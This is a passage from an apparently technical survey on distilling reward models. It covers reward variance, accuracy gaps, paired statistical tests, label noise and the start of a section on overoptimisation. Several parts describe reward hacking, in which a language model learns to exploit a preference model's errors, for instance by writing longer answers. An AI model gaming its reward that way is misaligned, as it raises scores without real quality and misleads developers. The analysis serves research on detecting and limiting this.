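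The advantage was temporary. With longer training, true quality levelled off sooner under the imperfect models and sometimes fell. The negative correlation is also largely due to the artificial model, which is perfectly accurate by construction and has the lowest reward variance. Razin and colleagues acknowledge that the relation between accuracy and improvement depends on which models are compared. The best predictor of improvement was an average of accuracy and reward variance, with a correlation of 0.94.

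The five trained models are a better guide to ordinary practice. A developer who tested them on the public dataset would choose the one trained without any of the language model's own answers, because it does best there, at 76.2%. But that model is the least accurate of the five on the answers it would have to score, and it has the lowest variance.

In a second experiment, Razin and colleagues trained several language models with four public preference models, whose RewardBench scores ranged from 65.4% to 90.9%. Which preference model helped most depended on the language model. The preference model with the lowest RewardBench score had the highest reward variance every time. The scores it gave rose the most during training, but true quality did not rise with them, because high variance speeds up learning whether or not the preference model is right.

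### What distillation could do to the spread

None of these experiments compares a student's reward variance with its teacher's, so the effect of distillation has to be inferred from the training losses.

A student trained by regression on the margin learns to predict the average teacher margin for pairs it cannot tell apart. If it sees no difference between two answers, its best prediction is a margin of zero. On data like the training data, a well-fitted student therefore has a smaller spread than its teacher:

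variance of student's margins = R² × variance of teacher's margins

R² is the share of the variation in the teacher's margins that the student explains. If R² is 60%, the student's typical margin is 77% as large as the teacher's. Soft labels should have a similar effect, because an uncertain student minimizes its loss by predicting a probability near the average.

The student probably keeps its score margins where answers differ obviously and loses them where they differ by one fact or one step of reasoning. Rescaling would not fix this, as it would if all the margins shrank by the same factor. Training pairs often come from different chat models, while reinforcement learning compares several answers from one language model to the same prompt, which tend to be more alike. The spread of scores may therefore shrink most during reinforcement learning.

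Training on hard labels keeps pushing margins up, so it may leave the student with a wider spread of scores than its teacher. If the student has learned to rely on answer length, much of that spread will reflect length, and the language model will quickly learn to write longer answers.

Comparing scores across a whole dataset can hide such changes. *When LLM Judge Scores Look Good but Best-of-N Decisions Fail* (2026) describes judges that agree well with a reference overall because both score the answers to some prompts higher than the answers to others. The judges' scores are much less informative about which answer to a given prompt is best. A high correlation between a student's scores and its teacher's could have the same cause. It would be more useful to have both models score several answers to each prompt, written by the language model they will train, and to compare the spread of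 scores within each prompt.

### How well accuracy predicts the trained language model

Doubts about accuracy predate the theory of reward variance. Wen, Lou and colleagues (2024), in *Rethinking Reward Model Evaluation*, trained ten preference models on the same 8-billion-parameter base, flipping a different share of the training labels for each. Each model served as the gold model in turn, with the other nine as imperfect proxies, which gave 90 combinations. For each combination, they measured how much of the possible improvement the proxy delivered:

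share of gain = (gold score after optimising on the proxy − gold score before) / (gold score after optimising on the gold model − gold score before)

The correlation between this share and accuracy on RewardBench was 0.75 for best-of-N selection and 0.64 for PPO, a standard reinforcement learning algorithm. Accuracy accounts for about 57% of the variation with best-of-N and 41% with PPO. Proxies with similar accuracy often produced different gains.

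Wen and colleagues also worked out what would happen if a proxy's score were the true score plus independent random noise, both normally distributed. Their equations reduce to a simple formula for the share of any increase in the proxy's score that is a real improvement:

real share = sin²(π × (accuracy − ½))

A teacher with 80% accuracy would have a real share of 65%, and a student with 77% would have 56%. In this idealised case, accuracy is all a developer needs to know, and a difference of three points matters a good deal. Some of the measured results did not follow the curve, which suggests that the errors were not just random noise. If a student favours long answers, its errors are more dangerous than random ones, because a language model can learn to trigger them.

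In *The Accuracy Paradox in RLHF*, Chen, Zhu and colleagues (2024) make the stronger claim that moderately accurate preference models produce better language models than highly accurate ones. They trained preference models to judge the relevance, factuality and completeness of long answers, and saved versions at different points in training. Accuracy ranged from 49% to 69% for relevance, 64% to 77% for factuality and 44% to 70% for completeness. They used these versions to train three sizes of T5, an older language model, with PPO. For all three qualities, the best T5 models came from preference models of moderate accuracy.

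This is weak evidence for choosing a less accurate student. The separate preference models that scored the results were only 70% to 78% accurate, so a higher score may not mean a better answer. The preference models being compared differed in training time, and Chen and colleagues acknowledge that they did not vary size or architecture. Reward variance explains only part of the result. The most helpful preference models gave more varied scores for relevance and completeness, but less varied ones for factuality.

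The most realistic test of the three 2024 studies used human votes. Frick and colleagues had each of nine preference models score 16 answers to each of 8,000 prompts. The highest-scoring answer became the chosen one and another became the rejected one. They trained Llama 3.1 8B on the resulting pairs with DPO, a method that learns directly from pairs, and put the nine resulting language models on Chatbot Arena, where they and a few baselines collected 12,190 votes. Three families supplied preference models of two sizes:

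| Preference model | Accuracy on earlier Arena votes | Arena score of the language model |
|---|---|---|
| Athene 70B | 66.6 | 1216 |
| Athene 8B | 64.6 | 1209 |
| InternLM2 20B | 61.0 | 1173 |
| InternLM2 7B | 62.1 | 1204 |
| Skywork 27B | 56.6 | 1173 |
| Skywork 8B | 62.4 | 1176 |
| Nemotron-4 340B | 59.3 | 1172 |
| No further training | | 1178 |

The larger preference model produced the better language model only in the Athene family, and its lead of 7 Arena points corresponds to winning about 51% of votes, well within the margin of error. In all three families, the more accurate preference model produced the higher-scoring language model, but the size of the accuracy gap poorly predicted the size of the difference in Arena scores. The InternLM2 preference models differed by one point in accuracy and their language models by 31 Arena points, while the Skywork preference models differed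 by nearly six points in accuracy and their language models by 3 Arena points.

Frick and colleagues tried twelve measures and concluded that accuracy on human votes was the best predictor of the results. Their study therefore supports using accuracy as a yardstick, provided the test resembles the eventual use. Accuracy on RewardBench was negatively correlated with the results, but the researchers had picked models that did well on RewardBench, and a narrow range of scores makes any correlation unreliable. The votes used to measure accuracy came from the same website as the final votes, which probably made accuracy on those votes a better predictor.

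They also found that a preference model's weakest categories predicted the result better than its average, with a correlation of up to 0.80. Their explanation is that a language model can exploit a weakness in any domain during training. *Reward Models are Metrics in a Trench Coat* (2025) builds on this idea by suggesting leaderboards that look for shortcomings instead of averaging scores. People who worry about hard cases therefore have a reason to care about the trained language model, too.

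More recent results give less support to accuracy as a yardstick. *When Errors Can Be Beneficial* (2026) describes training four language models of 1 to 3 billion parameters with each of 13 preference models. The rank correlation between a preference model's accuracy and how much the language model improved stayed below 0.4 and was sometimes negative. ArmoRM was again the gold model, but the trends were similar with a different gold model and with a GPT model as the judge.

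According to the paper, some errors do no harm. If a preference model scores a bad answer too high, but still below the language model's average, training makes the answer less likely anyway. Errors on answers the language model almost never writes have little effect. An error can even help. Suppose the best answer deserves 1, a mediocre one deserves 0.8 and all others deserve −1, and the language model already writes the mediocre answer much more often than the best one. With correct scores, training first concentrates on the mediocre answer and can stall there for a long time. If the preference model wrongly gives the mediocre answer −1, training moves straight towards the best one.

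Ignoring misrankings in which every losing answer scores below the language model's average usually made accuracy a better predictor, but the correlations stayed below 0.4. Two distilled students with the same number of errors can therefore differ in value, and the difference depends on the language model they train.

A larger preference model can still produce a better language model. *Nemotron-Cascade* (2025) trained a 7-billion-parameter language model with preference models of 7 to 72 billion parameters, using the same recipe each time. The largest gave the best style-corrected results on ArenaHard, a test of chat quality. It also gave about 3% higher accuracy than the smallest on a mathematics competition, while results on code differed by less than 1%. With the smallest preference model, the language model tended to raise its score by writing longer answers, but answer length stayed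 much more stable with the largest. In these experiments, preference models with higher RewardBench scores did not reliably produce better language models.

### Equal accuracy and different choices

Two preference models can score equally well on held-out data and still favour different answers in use. Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues studied this in *Helping or Herding?* (2023), using models that differed only by chance. They pretrained T5 five times at each of three sizes, changing only the random seed, and then finetuned each copy five times on the same preference data. This gave 25 preference models for each size and task.

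On held-out data, the 25 models were about equally accurate. On Reddit summaries, for example, the 3-billion-parameter models averaged 71.4% accuracy with a standard deviation of 0.8 points. But when two models with different pretraining seeds each picked the best of 16 new answers, they chose different ones more than half the time, at every model size and for both summaries and chat. Some of these disagreements must be harmless, because a set of 16 answers may include several good ones.

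A more serious problem is that when one model picked the best answer, models with other pretraining seeds scored that answer significantly lower than it did. Models with the same pretraining seed scored the answer higher than the others did, so they shared some of its errors. The gap did not disappear in larger models. During reinforcement learning on the summaries, the models' rankings of the language model's answers diverged more and more, especially when the penalty for moving away from the original language model was weak.

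A student is likely to diverge more from a teacher with a different base model than two copies of T5 with different seeds diverge from each other. A second preference model is better for checking the student's picks if its pretraining was different, since a closely related model may make the same mistakes. Averaging the scores of several students would reduce only the errors they do not share. *Theoretical Limits of Language Model Alignment* (2026) proves that optimising on such an average leads to the answers favoured by the models' shared bias, and students of one teacher are likely to share a bias.

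Whether differences between preference models show up also depends on how a developer uses their scores. *Variance-aware Reward Modeling with Anchor Guidance* (2026) compares several training methods for a 3-billion-parameter preference model, with a 13-billion-parameter model as the gold model. Ordinary Bradley-Terry training and two alternatives gave similar results in best-of-N selection. But under PPO, the language models trained with the two alternatives quickly got worse.

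### Best-of-N selection and shared ancestry

The case for accuracy is strong in best-of-N selection, where Razin and colleagues prove that a perfectly accurate preference model is always optimal. Malik and colleagues tested how well accuracy predicts selection quality in practice, using 113 preference models. Each model picked the best of 16 answers to questions from seven benchmarks in mathematics, coding, knowledge, reasoning, instruction following and chat. A model's average score on RewardBench 2 correlated at 0.87 with the quality of its picks. Factuality was the most predictive domain, which is a concern for small students because the smallest Skywork models lost much of their accuracy in that domain.

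RewardBench 2 scores predicted the results of reinforcement learning much less well. Malik and colleagues used 17 preference models to train Tulu 3 8B SFT, an open language model, with PPO. Low-scoring preference models gave poor results, but those scoring from 49.8% to 68.5% all raised the language model's average on nine benchmarks from 54.1 to roughly 60. DPO reached 60.3 with the same preference data.

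The tested range of nearly 19 points is wider than the gap of about 17 points between the 0.6-billion- and 8-billion-parameter Skywork models, although the 8-billion model scores well above that range. On this evidence, a student could lose many points without harming the language model. But the nine benchmarks may not measure the qualities that a better preference model improves. Malik and colleagues also reported the best checkpoint from each set of runs, so their results would not show any decline later in training.

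The starting point for training the preference model mattered more than its score. Results dropped sharply when the preference model and the language model started from different models, even for some of the highest scorers on RewardBench 2. Preference models built on Llama 3.1 8B Instruct worked badly even for Tulu, which descends from the same Llama base and differs only in later training. Changing the strength of the penalty for moving away from the original language model did not remove the problem. Results also fell when the preference model had been trained on different prompts than those used in PPO. Malik and colleagues therefore advise developers to apply the recipe of a high-scoring preference model to their own base instead of downloading the model itself.

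This could favour distillation. A large teacher will rarely share its starting point with an 8-billion-parameter language model, but a developer can build the student from the same one. The student might then train the language model better than the teacher would, despite its lower accuracy, though Malik and colleagues did not test distilled models. The rule may also be specific to PPO. In the DPO experiment by Frick and colleagues, the 7-billion-parameter InternLM2 model came from a different family than the Llama model it helped train, but it still produced the third-best of the nine language models.

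## Whether a measured accuracy gap is real, and how large it is

Much of the disagreement about small preference models is about gaps of a few percentage points of accuracy. A gap of that size can come from the choice of test pairs or from one lucky training run, and wrong labels can make a large gap look small.

### Sampling error and paired comparisons

Suppose a teacher and a student judge the same 3,000 held-out pairs. The teacher gets 2,400 right (80%) and the student gets 2,340 right (78%), so the gap is 2 points.

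| | Student right | Student wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Teacher right | 2,220 | 180 |
| Teacher wrong | 120 | 480 |

Another 3,000 pairs of the same kind would give a somewhat different gap. The standard error describes how much the gap typically varies between such samples. The interval within about two standard errors of the measured gap will contain the true gap 95% of the time.

The simplest calculation treats the two accuracies as if they came from separate tests. An accuracy *a* on N pairs has a standard error of √(*a*(1 − *a*)/N), which is 0.73 points for the teacher and 0.76 for the student. The standard error of the gap is then √(0.73² + 0.76²), or 1.05 points. The 95% confidence interval for the gap runs from −0.1 to 4.1 points, so by this calculation the student might be as good as the teacher.

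But both models judged the same pairs, and a pair that is easy for one is usually easy for the other. If a sample happens to contain many easy pairs, both accuracies rise and the gap barely changes. Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, therefore recommends working from the difference between the two models on each question. In this example the difference is +1 on 180 pairs, −1 on 120 pairs and 0 on the rest, which gives

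standard error = √(share of pairs where only one model is right − gap²) / √N = √(0.10 − 0.0004) / √3,000 = 0.58 points

The 95% interval now runs from 0.9 to 3.1 points, so the gap is very probably real. The unpaired calculation gave a wider interval because it effectively assumes that the two models' errors are unrelated. If they were, the models would disagree on 33% of the pairs, but they disagree on only 10%.

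McNemar's test, published in 1947, uses only the 300 pairs on which one model is right and the other wrong. If the models were equally accurate, each of these pairs would be as likely to favour the student as the teacher, like the toss of a fair coin. The test statistic is

(180 − 120)² / (180 + 120) = 12

Equally accurate models would produce a value above 3.84 about 5% of the time, and a value of 12 or more about once in 2,000 times. *When LLMs get significantly worse* (Kübler, Budhathoki and colleagues, 2026) uses a version of the test that calculates the coin-toss probability exactly and checks only whether the compressed model is worse. In one experiment, a compressed chat model with 8 billion parameters lost 0.79 points of accuracy over several benchmarks. A loss this small was hard to detect with the unpaired calculation, but by the exact test, equally accurate models would produce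 a result at least as unfavourable only about once in 60,000 times.

The 2,700 pairs on which the models agree have no effect on the test. Kübler and colleagues therefore suggest dropping questions on which the models are unlikely to differ, and cut one large benchmark almost in half while keeping most of the questions on which they did differ. A developer could likewise drop pairs on which the teacher's margin is very large, but accuracy on the remaining pairs would not be comparable with published figures.

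Miller also gives a formula for the size of test needed. For an 80% chance of detecting a gap at the usual 5% level, it reduces to roughly

pairs needed = 7.85 × (share of pairs where only one model is right) / gap²

If the two models disagree on 10% of pairs, detecting a 5-point accuracy gap takes about 310 pairs, a 2-point gap about 1,960 and a 1-point gap about 7,850. RewardBench has 2,985 pairs, enough to detect a 2-point gap but not a 1-point gap.

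These formulas assume that the pairs are independent. RM-Bench has nine comparisons for each prompt, one for every pairing of styles, so the 11,943 comparisons from its 1,327 prompts carry much less information than 11,943 separate prompts would. Miller found that accounting for this kind of grouping tripled the standard error of a model's score on a reading test with many questions about each passage.

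### Verdict flips

In the example, the student and teacher give different verdicts on 300 pairs, or 10% of the test, although their accuracies differ by only 2 points. Each of these disagreements is a verdict flip. Flips from right to wrong and flips from wrong to right offset each other, so the accuracy gap reflects only the difference between their numbers.

In *Accuracy is Not All You Need*, Dutta, Kwatra and colleagues (2024) drew attention to flips, which are answers that change from right to wrong or from wrong to right. They tested chat models before and after quantisation, which shrinks a model by storing its weights with fewer bits. Accuracy on seven benchmarks changed by at most 2 points, but up to 13.6% of answers flipped.

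Compression corrects nearly as many of a model's answers as it spoils. Dutta and colleagues explain this by the gap in probability between the model's chosen option and the next most likely one. Compression changes the probabilities slightly, which is enough to change an answer only when two options are close, and they are close more often when the model is wrong. On a four-option knowledge test, one form of compression changed 5.0% of a 70-billion-parameter model's correct answers and 13.2% of its wrong ones.

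Gains and losses cancel even more easily with preference pairs, because changing a wrong verdict always makes it right. In the worked example, the student reverses 7.5% of the teacher's correct verdicts and 20% of its wrong ones, for a net loss of 2 percentage points in accuracy.

*Certifying Compressed Language Models* (Singh, 2026) collected 1,707 comparisons between a compressed language model and its original. The typical share of flips, meaning questions that only one of the two models got right, was about five times the typical accuracy gap. In 145 comparisons the two accuracies were identical, but in 128 of those the models still got different questions right. A distilled student probably produces more flips than these models did, because it is a separately trained network and often has a different base model from its teacher.

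Dutta and colleagues argue that a compressed model should behave like the original, so developers should report flips as well as accuracy. In their tests on open-ended conversations, with GPT-4 as the judge, models with many flips did significantly worse than the originals. Kübler and colleagues object that rounding errors can change a language model's answers even without compression, so a count of flips does not prove damage. This objection is weaker for preference models, because they produce a single score rather than a long text in which small errors can build up. When Huang and colleagues moved the filler tokens from one side of each text to the other in their 6.9-billion-parameter summarisation model, the average score changed by only about 0.0005. Rounding errors of that size would change which text the model prefers only when the two scores are nearly equal.

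How much flips matter depends on how the student is used. If a developer filters 10 million pairs with the student from the example instead of its teacher, the student will judge about 1 million of them differently, making 600,000 new errors and correcting 400,000 of the teacher's. A developer who wants clean data on average may accept that, but one who relies on earlier checks of the teacher may not.

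On best-of-four tests such as RewardBench 2, two models can also choose different wrong answers, and counting only right and wrong answers misses these differences. On the multiple-choice tests of Dutta and colleagues, including these differences would have raised the number of flips by 20% to 40%.

### Tests that find no difference

Failing to find a difference does not prove that the student is as good as its teacher, though a developer who hopes so may take it as proof. The smaller the test, the more likely it is to miss a real loss of accuracy. Suppose the test had only 300 pairs, with 18 that only the teacher gets right and 12 that only the student does. The gap is still 2 points, but McNemar's statistic falls to 1.2, far below the significance threshold of 3.84. The 95% interval runs from −1.6 to 5.6 points, so the student could be almost 6 points worse.

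Singh recommends instead that the developer first state a tolerance, the largest gap that would be acceptable, and then check whether the whole 90% interval for the gap lies within it. In the example with 3,000 pairs, that interval runs from 1.05 to 2.95 points. The student is therefore within 3 points of its teacher, but the developer cannot claim that it is within 2.

If the two models are in fact equally accurate, an 80% chance of showing it takes

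pairs needed = 6.18 × (share of flips) / tolerance²

With 10% flips and a tolerance of 2 points, the required sample is about 1,550 pairs. With 20% flips it is about 3,090, slightly more than RewardBench contains. Halving the tolerance to 1 point quadruples both numbers. Singh examined 16 published claims that a compressed model was equivalent to its original, and none came with a numerical tolerance set in advance.

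### Small subsets and the choice of average

In the Skywork results, Liu and colleagues report that their 1.7-billion-parameter Qwen3 model beats the 4-billion-parameter one on JudgeBench, 72.9% to 69.5%. The larger model is ahead on all six other scores.

Because Tan and colleagues give the number of pairs in each part of JudgeBench, the percentages can only correspond to these counts:

| Subset | Pairs | 1.7B right | 4B right |
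|---|---|---|---|
| Knowledge | 154 | 103 | 103 |
| Reasoning | 98 | 68 | 63 |
| Mathematics | 56 | 47 | 45 |
| Coding | 42 | 30 | 28 |
| All | 350 | 248 | 239 |

The smaller model leads by nine pairs, two of them coding pairs. Nobody has published how often the two models disagree, but under an exact McNemar test, a lead of nine would be significant at the 5% level only if they disagreed on 17 pairs or fewer, about 5% of all the pairs. Models of different sizes probably disagree more often than that, so the reversal is most likely due to chance.

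Liu and colleagues' averaging method also makes the lead look larger. They average the percentages for the four subsets, which gives a lead of 3.4 points. Over all 350 pairs, the models score 70.9% and 68.3%, a difference of 2.6 points. Averaging by subset gives coding a quarter of the weight with only 12% of the pairs, and one coding pair counts as much as 3.7 knowledge pairs.

The choice of average can change which model scores higher. Tan and colleagues average over pairs, which puts a 20-billion-parameter InternLM2 preference model ahead of an early 8-billion-parameter Skywork model, 63.4% to 62.3%. Giving their subset scores equal weight puts the smaller model ahead, 62.5% to 61.9%.

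Mixing figures from the two papers would be worse. At its highest effort setting, OpenAI's reasoning model o3-mini scores 80.9% in Tan and colleagues' table and 86.2% in Liu and colleagues', although both tables give the same subset scores. A reader who took the teacher's figure from one paper and the student's from the other could add about 5 points to a gap, or hide a gap of that size.

Averaging over pairs weights each domain by how many pairs the test happens to include, while averaging over subsets weights all domains equally. A developer would do better to weight each domain by how often it will occur in use. But if half of the expected prompts concern code, 42 coding pairs are too few to rely on, because the standard error of a single model's coding score is about 7 points. That error is also a reason for caution about the domain gaps that critics of small models cite.

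### Label noise

Sampling error can make a measured gap too large or too small. Random errors in the test labels make it too small on average. Suppose a model is right about a share *a* of the pairs, and a share *e* of the labels is wrong at random. The model then matches the label when both are right or when both are wrong:

measured accuracy = *a*(1 − *e*) + (1 − *a*)*e* = *e* + (1 − 2*e*)*a*

Subtracting the student's measured accuracy from the teacher's removes the first term:

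measured gap = (1 − 2*e*) × true gap

If 25% of the labels are wrong, the measured gap is half the true one. A teacher that is right 90% of the time would score 70%, and a student that is right 80% of the time would score 65%. If 10% of the labels are wrong, they would score 82% and 74%.

Wrong labels also make the gap harder to detect. They shrink the measured gap but leave the standard error about the same, because they don't change how often the two models disagree. With 25% of the labels wrong, detecting a given true gap takes four times as many pairs as it would with perfect labels.

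Agreement between annotators gives a rough estimate of the noise. If two people each choose wrongly with probability *e*, independently of each other, they agree when both are right or both are wrong. Their agreement rate A is therefore (1 − *e*)² + *e*², and rearranging gives

1 − 2*e* = √(2A − 1)

The square root is the share of the true gap that remains visible when each label comes from one such annotator.

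| Judgments compared | Agreement | Implied label errors | Share of the true gap that remains |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two researchers, on summaries | 73% | 16% | 68% |
| Two experts, on research reports | 71% | 17% | 65% |
| One person, three days apart | 68% | 20% | 60% |
| Crowdworkers and researchers, on chat | 63% | 25% | 51% |
| One person, three days apart, slight preferences only | 59% | 29% | 41% |

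The figure for researchers, from Stiennon and colleagues, has a margin of error of 4 points. The figure for chat, from Bai and colleagues, implies 25% noise, which halves a measured accuracy gap.

The experts' figure of 71.4% comes from *Learning Query-Specific Rubrics from Human Preferences for DeepResearch Report Generation* (2026), in which three experts judged each of 5,651 pairs of long reports. Agreement was higher on law and science than on the arts and daily life. The paper treats 71.4% as a practical upper bound for any model trained on these labels, but this is probably too low. The experts may share a view that each sometimes departs from by mistake, and a model that learned this view would match each of them more often than they match each other. If 17% of each expert's labels were random errors, a perfect model would match the other 83%.

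The two figures for repeated judgments come from *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026), a paper on how chat models use what they remember about a person. Ten participants repeated 75 comparisons after three days. They preferred the same answer both times in 51 of the 75, but in only 17 of the 29 where their first preference had been slight. Although the sample is small, the paper responded sensibly by testing models only on pairs with a strong original preference.

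Better instructions can also reduce noise. For *Multimodal RewardBench* (2025), a test with images as well as text, three annotators judged whether each answer was correct. Better instructions raised the share of unanimous judgments from 61% to 75%. If their errors were independent, each annotator's error rate fell from about 15% to 9%.

Automatic labels also contain errors. Tan and colleagues found that the program checking answers for JudgeBench had marked some correct answers wrong because of their formatting. They had a language model check the answers separately and discarded those on which it disagreed with the program.

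The formula assumes that label errors are spread evenly, which real ones are not. Only the pairs on which the two models disagree affect the gap, so *e* should be the error rate on those pairs. If the models disagree mostly about near-ties, where people are least consistent, the measured gap shrinks more than you would expect from the annotators' overall agreement rate. Errors can also favour one model. If annotators tend to choose the longer answer and the student does too, the student gets credit for its bias, and the gap may even reverse.

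### The chance level

On pairs, a model that has learned nothing scores 50%. A fall from 75% to 70% sounds like a loss of one fifteenth, but the teacher was only 25 points above chance and the student is 20 points above it. The student has lost a fifth of the signal:

share of signal lost = (teacher's accuracy − student's accuracy) / (teacher's accuracy − chance) = 5 / 25 = 20%

On a pairwise test, where chance is 50%, a 5-point drop removes 11% of the accuracy above chance if accuracy falls from 95% to 90%, and half of it if accuracy falls from 60% to 55%. On a best-of-four test, where chance is 25%, a fall from 75% to 70% removes 10%.

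Measuring a loss as a share of the larger model's accuracy above chance (50%) can change which of two losses looks worse. From the Qwen3 Skywork model with 8 billion parameters to the one with 0.6 billion, accuracy falls by 8.5 points on RewardBench (93.7% to 85.2%) and 5.3 points on the Chatbot Arena votes in PPE (70.6% to 65.3%). As a share of accuracy above chance, the loss is 19% on RewardBench and 26% on the votes.

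Chance correction also removes the effect of random label errors, because these errors shrink the gap and the teacher's lead over chance by the same factor, leaving their ratio unchanged. In the earlier example with 25% noise, the true accuracies of 90% and 80% give a loss of 10/40, or 25%, and the measured accuracies of 70% and 65% give 5/20, also 25%. The share of signal lost is therefore better for comparing tests with different amounts of noise. It becomes unreliable when the teacher is barely above chance, because the divisor is small.

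The right chance level is less obvious when the teacher is an LLM judge. JudgeBench gives a judge credit only for verdicts that stay the same when the answers are swapped, so a judge that guesses at random each time would score 25%, not 50%. Tan and colleagues describe GPT-4o's 50.9% with a simple prompt as no better than random guessing, which is too harsh under their own scoring rule. A preference model with the same score would be close to guessing, because its chance level is 50%.

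### Variation between training runs

Two students trained with the same recipe can differ in accuracy because of the random seed, which determines the starting values of the new scoring layer and the order of the training data. Huang and colleagues trained each of their summarisation preference models four times, and the standard deviation in overall accuracy was 0.2 points at 1 billion parameters, 0.3 at 2.8 billion and 0.4 at 6.9 billion. The 2-point gap between the two larger sizes is therefore much larger than the seed would explain.

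The variation was much larger on small parts of the test, so a reported weakness in one domain may come from a single unlucky run. On one batch of labels, the 1-billion-parameter model averaged 57.7% with a standard deviation of 3.1 points. For some confidence ratings on news summaries, the standard deviation exceeded 9 points.

*ActiveUltraFeedback* (2026) reports similar figures on RewardBench 2, a more recent test, using five versions of an 8-billion-parameter preference model, each trained with a different seed.

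| RewardBench 2 | Standard deviation, five seeds | Standard deviation, same seed five times |
|---|---|---|
| Factuality | 1.9 | 0.5 |
| Focus | 2.9 | 0.6 |
| Mathematics | 3.0 | 0.7 |
| Precise instruction following | 3.1 | 0.7 |
| Safety | 3.6 | 0.6 |
| Ties | 7.2 | 0.8 |
| Average | 1.1 | 0.4 |

Repeating the training with the same seed changed the results only slightly, so rounding errors and hardware cause little of the variation. Across different seeds, the standard deviation is 1.1 points, so two runs of the same recipe will often differ by 1 or 2 points and occasionally by 3. On Ties, they will often differ by 10. The choice of seed could therefore easily explain the 5.5-point gap on Ties between the Skywork models with 4 and 8 billion parameters, unless the Skywork models' far larger training set made them more stable.

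The choice of training data also adds some variation. Liu and colleagues trained preference models on three similarly composed sets of pairs, and the models' average scores differed by up to 0.6 points.

Whether this variation matters depends on the claim. A developer choosing between a teacher and one finished student needs only the paired test, because those are the two models that will be used. A claim about a recipe or a model size also has to allow for the seed:

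standard error for a recipe ≈ √(sampling error² + seed standard deviation² / number of runs)

In the worked example, the sampling error is 0.58 points and the seed standard deviation is 1.1, so a 2-point gap measured from a single run has a standard error of 1.24 points. The 95% interval runs from −0.4 to 4.4 points, so one student is not enough to show that the recipe loses accuracy. If the 2-point gap were an average over five students, the interval would run from about 0.5 to 3.5.

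Small students make such repetition affordable. Zhou and colleagues' student took about three GPU-hours to train, so five would take about 15.

### What a comparison should publish

Singh proposes that anyone who claims equivalence should state a tolerance, test against it with a paired method, report flips beside the accuracy gap, give the number of test items required and used, and release the result on every item. For a distilled preference model, the source of the labels and the number of training runs belong on the list too. The minimum for the worked example might look like this, with invented figures for annotator agreement and training runs:

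| What to publish | Worked example |
|---|---|
| Test pairs and source of labels | 3,000 pairs, one human label each, 73% agreement between annotators |
| Counts for each domain and overall | Both right 2,220, only teacher 180, only student 120, neither 480 |
| Gap with a paired 95% interval | 2.0 points, from 0.9 to 3.1 |
| Verdict flips | 10% |
| Tolerance stated in advance | 3 points, met; about 690 pairs needed if the models are equally accurate |
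| Method of averaging | Over pairs |
| Training runs | Five students, standard deviation 1.1 points |
| Verdicts on every pair | Released as a file |

The four counts are the most useful item because a reader can use them to calculate both accuracies, the gap, its standard error, McNemar's statistic and the share of signal lost. Here the student loses 2 of the teacher's 30 points above chance, or 7%. Given 73% agreement between annotators, the true gap is probably closer to 3 points than 2.

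Releasing the verdict on each pair lets others reweight the domains, correct bad labels and test the gap on the pairs they care about. Singh examined 16 claims, and none came with item-by-item results for the tests it relied on.

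## Whether a small gap stays small when answers are optimised against the model

A held-out test uses answers that nobody picked for their scores. Best-of-N selection and reinforcement learning favour the answers the preference model scores highest, and some of those score highly only because the model is wrong about them. A student that trails its teacher by two points on held-out pairs may therefore fall further behind once a developer optimises answers against it.

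### Why high scores attract errors

A preference model's score for an answer is the answer's true quality plus an error. The top-scoring answer in a long list usually ranks first partly because it is good and partly because the error raised its score. The longer the list, the larger that error tends to be.

*Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (Gao, Schulman and Hilton, 2022) gives an example. A language model answered the riddle "What is full of holes but still holds water?" thousands of times, and a preference model with 12 million parameters picked the answer it scored highest. Out of 10 answers it picked "A sponge", which is correct. Out of 100 it picked an answer about a tornado, which it scored 0.90, compared with 0.23 for the sponge. The gold model, whose scores were treated as the truth, gave the tornado answer −0.34 and the sponge 0.48.

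Overoptimisation means pushing up the preference model's score so far that true quality stalls or falls. It is a case of Goodhart's law, the adage that a measure stops being a good one when it becomes a target.

To say how far someone has pushed, researchers measure how much the distribution of answers has changed. The usual measure is the KL divergence:

KL = average of log(new probability of the answer / original probability of the answer)

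The average runs over answers from the new distribution, and the logarithm is natural. If nothing has changed, the KL divergence is 0. If a language model now always gives an answer that it used to give 1% of the time, the KL divergence is log 100, or 4.6. For best-of-N selection there is a simple formula:

KL = log N − (N − 1)/N

This gives 0.6 for best-of-4, 1.8 for best-of-16 and 5.9 for best-of-1,000. Once N is large, doubling it adds only about 0.7.

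### The simplest model

Suppose that the true quality of the answers to a prompt and their scores follow a joint normal distribution with correlation *r*. Pairwise accuracy then determines *r*:

accuracy = 1/2 + arcsin(*r*)/π

The formula above comes from a relation between Kendall's tau and *r* that Greiner published in 1909. Tau is the share of pairs that two measures put in the same order minus the share they put in opposite orders. For normal data, it equals (2/π) arcsin(*r*). *Bayesian Estimation of Kendall's tau Using a Latent Normal Approach* (2017) restates this relation, which also appears in *The Bivariate Normal Copula* (2009). If there are no ties, tau is twice the accuracy minus one, and substituting this into the relation gives the formula.

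The improvement from best-of-N selection is equally simple:

gain = *r* × expected maximum of N standard normal draws

The gain is measured in standard deviations of true quality. The expected maximum is 1.03 for 4 draws, 1.77 for 16, 2.34 for 64 and 3.24 for 1,000.

A teacher with 75% accuracy has an *r* of 0.71, and a student with 70% has an *r* of 0.59, so the student's gain is 17% smaller at every N. With 16 answers, the teacher improves quality by 1.25 standard deviations and the student by 1.04. The student would need about 37 answers to match the teacher's best-of-16, and about 250 to match its best-of-64, because each further answer adds less than the one before.

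The cost of a five-point loss depends on the starting accuracy:

| Accuracy | *r* | Best-of-16 gain | Gain lost if accuracy falls by 5 points |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 0.95 | 1.68 | 6% |
| 80% | 0.81 | 1.43 | 13% |
| 75% | 0.71 | 1.25 | 17% |
| 70% | 0.59 | 1.04 | 23% |
| 60% | 0.31 | 0.55 | 49% |

The student's own scores don't show the loss, because they can rise more than a more accurate model's scores even when the answers improve less. Gao and colleagues prove that, under the independent normal noise that Wen and colleagues also assumed, the fraction of any rise in the score that is real equals the fraction of the score's variance that comes from true quality, or *r*². In best-of-16 selection, the 75% model's score rises by 2.50, of which 1.25 is real, while the 70% model's score rises by 3.00, of which 1.04 is real.

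Trained models can behave this way too. *Mitigating Reward Hacking in RLHF via Bayesian Non-negative Reward Modeling* (2026) compares three training methods for preference models of about 2 billion parameters, each picking from up to 405 answers. The model with ordinary Bradley-Terry training scored its own picks higher than the other two scored theirs, but a 7-billion-parameter gold model scored its picks the lowest of the three.

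### When the simple model fails

In the normal model, a gap in accuracy reduces the gain by a fixed share, and true quality never falls as N grows. Both conclusions depend on assumptions that real preference models can violate.

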